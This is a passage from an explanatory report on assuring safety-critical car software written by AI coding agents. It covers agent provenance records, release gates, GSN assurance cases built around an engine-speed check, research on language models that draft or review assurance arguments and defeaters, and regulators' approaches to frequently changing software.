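| Profile | What the agent does | What the record is about | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development with a person in the loop | Edits code while a developer works with it | The commit | Compulsory |
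| Autonomous development | Takes a task and commits code with nobody watching | The commit | None before the commit |
| Code review | Classifies a change and approves or rejects it | The reviewed commit | None for negligible changes |
| Customer support | Resolves a customer's case | The session log or the case | Optional |

The support profile is of little relevance to safety-critical code, but the other three apply well. In the autonomous profile, a rule requiring a reviewer would block the change until a person had looked at it. In the sample record for the first profile, the same developer is both owner and reviewer, so a team working at a high integrity level would need a stricter rule.

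The format also makes the model's identity optional, though it requires the name and version of the agent's software. It has no dedicated field for test results or coverage, so a safety team would have to add them or search the session logs for them.

A gate can easily check whether a field is present or a model is on an approved list, but this kind of comparison can't establish whether the code meets a written requirement. For such questions, Kainan and Hershman suggest having a language model read the logs and sign its verdict. In their example, one Claude model checks the work of another, which raises the problem of shared errors discussed earlier.

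### Blocking a release and investigating a fault

Bucaioni and colleagues are partly right that assurance relies too much on post hoc measures. An audit cannot prevent defects, because by the time an auditor reads the record, the agent has written the code and other code may already depend on it.

Code can wait for weeks between being written and being released, and a defect found in that time injures nobody. A release gate that blocks any version without a complete record therefore protects the public, even though it runs only after the code is written. The team has to configure the gate to treat missing evidence as a failure, because GitHub, for example, counts a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied.

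Records also provide part of the traceability that the standards require. The entry for the engine-speed function links requirement ENG-12 to a code version and three tests. These links do not replace verifying the code against the requirement.

After a release, the same records help the team find related faults. If fault B appears in one function, the team can search for every commit by the same model version and every session that used the sensor without opening its manual. A manufacturer should therefore keep development records for as long as the product is in service. The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months, which Kainan and Hershman describe, covers only high-risk systems.

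Investigators may also want to repeat the agent's run, but the same request can produce different code the next time. In *Watson*, Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the reasoning of models that do not write any down. Using the same model and settings did not guarantee the same output, so one of their methods discards every reconstruction that ends in a different answer. The system then hides parts of the prompt to see which ones influenced the original answer. The result is a well-supported guess about the model's reasoning.

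Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how often a fault occurs. Suppose investigators give the agent the original engine-speed request 30 times, and fault B appears in 24 of the results. They then add the sensor's unit to the request and run it another 30 times, and the fault appears once. The missing unit is then very probably the cause, even if none of the 60 programs is identical to the one in the car. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the investigators cannot run this experiment and have only the saved code and logs.

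## Putting the evidence into an assurance case

A proof, a hardware test and a signed log support different statements about the software, and none of them alone is enough to show that the car is acceptably safe. An assurance case is the argument that connects them. An assurance case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

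### Claims, argument, context and evidence

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle at the top. Below it, a "strategy" in a parallelogram explains how smaller claims together support it. Each branch ends in a circle, called a "solution", that refers to evidence such as a test report.

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to its support. Arrows with hollow heads run from a claim to its context, such as the car model, and to assumptions, which are accepted as true without support. A hollow diamond marks a claim whose support is incomplete.

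The reasoning that connects evidence to a claim needs as much attention as the evidence. An assurance case that cites a test report under a claim also needs to explain why the result supports that claim.

### A small case for the engine-speed check

The top claim might be "The engine-speed check in version 4e7a is acceptably safe in this model of car". The context gives the integrity level (ASIL D), the sensor's part number and the fact that the car has a stop-start system. The strategy is to argue separately about the requirement, the code, its integration with the hardware, and its operation on the road.

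| Claim | Evidence | Fault that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: ENG-12 describes the right behaviour in every engine mode | Hazard analysis, and a review by an engineer who knows the car | C |
| Code: given a speed in rpm, the function does what ENG-12 requires | Proof against a contract, or tests that include 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 rpm | A |
| Integration: on the real hardware, the function receives the true speed in rpm, in time to act | The sensor's manual, a run at 2000 rpm checked with a separate instrument, and timing tests | B |
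| Operation: the company will detect and correct dangerous behaviour in service | Trials of the monitor with injected faults, and a procedure for field reports | None directly |

Fault A, the mistaken `>=`, makes the code claim false even if the branch ends in genuine evidence. The sample record in the previous section lists passing tests at 300, 2000 and 7000 rpm, but these don't cover the limits. A reviewer who checks only that every claim has a document under it will find nothing wrong.

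Fault B, the wrong units, makes the integration claim false. The code claim remains true because it begins "given a speed in rpm". If the team writes "the sensor reports plain rpm" in the case as an assumption, an engineer can check it against the manual.

Fault C, the forgotten stop-start system, makes the requirement claim false, even though the code and integration claims may be true and well supported. Monitoring in service might reveal the fault, but only after the cars are on the road.

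The top claim depends on all four supporting claims. If an assessor considered each one 95% likely to be true, the top claim could be as little as 80% likely, because the four 5% doubts can add up to 20%. More testing of the code would not reduce the doubt about the requirement.

### Claims that a coding agent adds

When an agent writes the function, the team needs three more claims about whether the evidence can be trusted, and the sample record supports them poorly.

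| Added claim | Evidence needed | What the sample record offers |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate checks covered everything the agent changed | The list of required checks with their results, and trials with seeded faults | No test at 6000 rpm and none with the real sensor |
| The checks were independent enough | Who or what wrote the code, tests and reviews, what each of them had read, and how often they miss the same seeded faults | A. Novak as both owner and reviewer |
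| The record matches the released version | Digests that link the results to the source code and to the program installed in the car | Results tied to version 4e7a, but no link to the installed program |

A team would also put its argument that the agent needs no tool qualification under the claim about adequate checks. These claims mostly belong under the code and integration branches. If a model helped write ENG-12 or the monitor, the requirement and operation branches need them too. A team can use the GSN standard's extension for confidence arguments to keep these claims separate from those about the car.

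### Models that draft the argument

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA safety researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for these uses. They found 14 relevant works, eight of which tested how well the models performed.

Four works quizzed models about notation, with questions such as how many elements a goal structure has. Manuals on the internet contain the answers. Six compared model output with examples that people had written. In one, a model looked for objections to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the objections people had found. But the examples were older than the models' training data, so the models may have been reproducing them. The examples were also small academic cases that left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded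 that nobody had yet shown the method to work for full safety arguments.

They also list 14 open questions, several of them about missing evidence, such as whether anyone will seek more evidence when the argument requires it, notice evidence against a claim, or realise that an unusual system requires a different kind of test. Suppose a model has to support the integration claim from the files in the project folder. The claim requires a report of a test with the real sensor, but no such report exists and none of the files mention that it is missing. The model may cite the unit-test report instead, as the closest match.

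Graydon and Lehman argue that "the thinking is the hard part", so a model that drafts the text mostly saves typing. Someone still has to check the draft, which is a different task from writing it, and they say nobody knows how well people do it. They fear that automation will make the necessary thinking both harder and more tempting to skip. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people write good cases because of the struggle or despite it. If the struggle helps, a tool that removes it also removes some of the benefit.

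Graydon and Lehman add that a fair trial would compare models with simpler aids as well as with unaided people. A checklist of common objections might help engineers just as much. Models have improved greatly since the survey, so its argument based on their factual errors is now weaker, but that improvement doesn't show whether a supervisor will notice a missing test.

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer industrial trial that counted missing references. An agent searched a company's documents and drafted 70 assurance cases for a wildfire-monitoring system. The cases concerned security under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, not physical safety. Of the 356 evidence items, 49 did not cite a document.

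Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the 49 evidence items without a citation as useful signs of gaps in the documentation, though in some cases the search may just have failed. The 307 references came from 42 sources, and they did not measure whether these sources supported the claims. The 86% citation rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of evidence items with documented support.

### Models that review the argument

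Yu and colleagues tested models as reviewers. They chose four published cases, for a lane-management system, a self-driving car's trajectory predictor, an infusion pump and a messaging server. Four models reviewed each case against the GSN standard's four criteria:

- whether a reader can follow the links from claims to evidence
- whether the structure obeys the rules, for example without circular arguments
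- whether the wording is complete and unambiguous
- whether the argument withstands criticism

The researchers used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with a worked example. They ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. An assessor scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures. Coherence here means freedom from invented or nonsensical content. The averages below are for the prompts with a worked example.

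| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Every model did best on informativeness and worst on usefulness, so a detailed review was not necessarily helpful. This was partly because the models lacked the documents that the cases referred to and wrongly reported their absence as a problem.

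The infusion pump's assurance case had two claims labelled G3. The first, about giving too much of the drug, had no support, but the second, about giving too little, did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported only the first as unsupported, while Gemini reported both. All four models missed some unsupported claims elsewhere. An ordinary program can find every claim that has no arrow to support, so a team should use one for that check instead of a language model.

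The models gave the cases similar ratings on average but disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues had no reference list of flaws, so they could not calculate what share the models found. One person scored all 960 reviews, and the models are now old. A stronger trial would plant known flaws, for instance by removing the real-sensor test from the engine-speed case, and count how many each reviewer found.

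*ARGOS* (2026) compares model judges with people on 108 safety scenarios for robots. The models rated the scenarios about 1.5 points too high. They also failed to mark down generic, repetitive scenarios, which the paper calls "Correct Nonsense". For a robot carrying hot water, one method listed six variations of the same slipping risk.

### Doubts recorded as challenges

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a test in which the function rejects 6000 rpm. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that none of the tests used 6000 rpm. The code may still be right, but the tests don't show that it is. GSN has an extension for attaching defeaters to a claim and marking the parts of the case they defeat.

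Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording them. A card for fault B might read as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | A simulator supplied plain rpm in the tests, so they do not support the integration claim |
| Where? | The speed sensor's input |
| When? | During the review of version 4e7a |
| Who? | The sensor engineer, or the model that raised the doubt and its version |
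| Why does it matter? | With the wrong unit, the function could miss a stall |
| How will the team resolve it? | Run the engine at 2000 rpm with a separate instrument, and reopen the card if the sensor or its driver changes |

Gohar and colleagues would also keep the challenges the team rejected, along with the reasons, so that a later reviewer can check whether those reasons still hold. They tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

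Language models can produce many challenges to an assurance case, but experts disagree about which ones are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 model-written challenges in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. The challenges were to assurance cases for an adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two experts had scored each challenge from 0 to 2 on how well it identified what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. One challenge called the cruise control's radar and machine learning "uncertain" without naming a claim, and scored 0 for location.

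For the cruise control, the experts gave the same score for "why" on 42 of 75 challenges. Given how often each expert used each score, chance alone would produce about 57% agreement:

observed agreement = 42 / 75 = 56%

kappa = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The experts therefore agreed no more often than chance would predict. Their highest kappa on any part of either case was 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the scores that both experts shared, and it reached an average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84. Such a program is more consistent than two people, but it has learned to recognise specific, well-argued challenges, which can still be false.

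Checking false challenges takes time:

hours per genuine challenge = hours to check one / share that are genuine

Suppose a model raises 200 challenges, 20 of them genuine, and an engineer needs 15 minutes for each. The review takes 50 hours, or 2.5 hours per genuine challenge. It is worthwhile if even one of those challenges would have kept a dangerous fault out of the cars. It adds little if hazard analysis had already found all 20, and Graydon and Lehman point out that published defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power.

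A false challenge does more harm if the team believes it. A model might write that 6000 rpm damages the engine and that the function should therefore reject that speed. An engineer who accepts this and changes `>` to `>=` introduces fault A. The team should require each challenge to cite a document, a line of code or a test before anyone acts on it.

The number of challenges can also mislead an assessor. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can game poorly documented challenges to create false confidence. A case with 200 resolved challenges looks thoroughly examined, even if none concerned the sensor's unit.

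### Keeping the case current

When agents change the code every day, the team has to know which evidence each change affects.

| Change | Evidence it invalidates | Evidence that still stands |
|---|---|---|
| An agent edits the function | Proof, tests, coverage, code review and timing results for that function | The review of the requirement |
| The team revises ENG-12 | The review of the requirement, and the contract, tests and monitor rules based on it | The sensor's manual and measurements |
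| The car gets a different sensor | Integration tests and any assumption about units | Proof of the code, if the function still receives rpm |
| The team updates the compiler | Tests and timing results on the target hardware | Proofs about the source code |
| Someone finds a defect in a checking tool | Passes from the affected versions of that tool | Results from other tools |
| The coding agent gets a new model | Estimates of how often the agent errs and which faults its checkers share | Evidence for code that has not changed |

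Replacing the model doesn't change the code already in the car, so the team doesn't have to verify all of it again. Before accepting new code, the team should reconsider the agent's tool classification and confirm that its file restrictions and hooks still work. It should also repeat the seeded-fault trials, because the new model may share more errors with the models that review its work. If the old model's review was used as evidence, the saved review still applies to the version it covered, although it may be impossible to repeat.

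Changes to other code can also affect the engine-speed check. A new logging routine, for example, might delay the check beyond its 100-millisecond limit. The team therefore has to repeat the integration and timing tests for each release, even where the traceability links show no connection between the changed code and the check.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how software could manage this. After a change, the software would label each claim valid, invalid or uncertain and estimate the effort needed to produce new evidence. Tools would rerun the checks that take little effort, and people would handle those that take more or are critical. The researchers have implemented only the design stage, for an example robot that inspects nuclear sites. When results from one of the two model checkers change,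 a plug-in rewrites the relevant part of the argument. Engineers still link the other checker's results by hand, and someone has to judge whether a weaker result supports the same claim.

Finding the affected claims also takes human work. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that follows traceability links but needs manual inspection to remove false alarms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests arguing that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, and keeping a tested way to return to the old one. The proposal concerns AI products, but the same argument could work for ordinary code, though any fault that both versions share, such as fault C, would remain.

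Suppose agents merge 30 changes a day, and each change leaves two claims that take a person 20 minutes each to settle. Settling them all would take 20 hours of work a day. Since only released versions reach drivers, a team could instead rerun the automatic checks after every change and have people settle the open claims before each release.

### What regulators accept

The two closest existing arrangements apply to AI inside the product. Neither lets a manufacturer release a coding agent's daily changes just because the product's assurance case updates automatically.

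The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some changes to AI-enabled medical devices without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan before the device goes on sale. Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA guidance does not cover an agent that rewrites the conventional code of an infusion pump, because the pump itself contains no AI.

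In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules on automated driving that require audited safety management throughout a vehicle's life (UN News, 2026). According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests. This approach suits software that changes often, but the rules cover automated driving systems, not an ordinary engine-speed check.

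After the forum's vote, participating countries still had six months from the United Nations' notification to object, and the binding regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The details of updates were also unfinished. In May 2026, the working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics, according to a document on GlobalAutoRegs.
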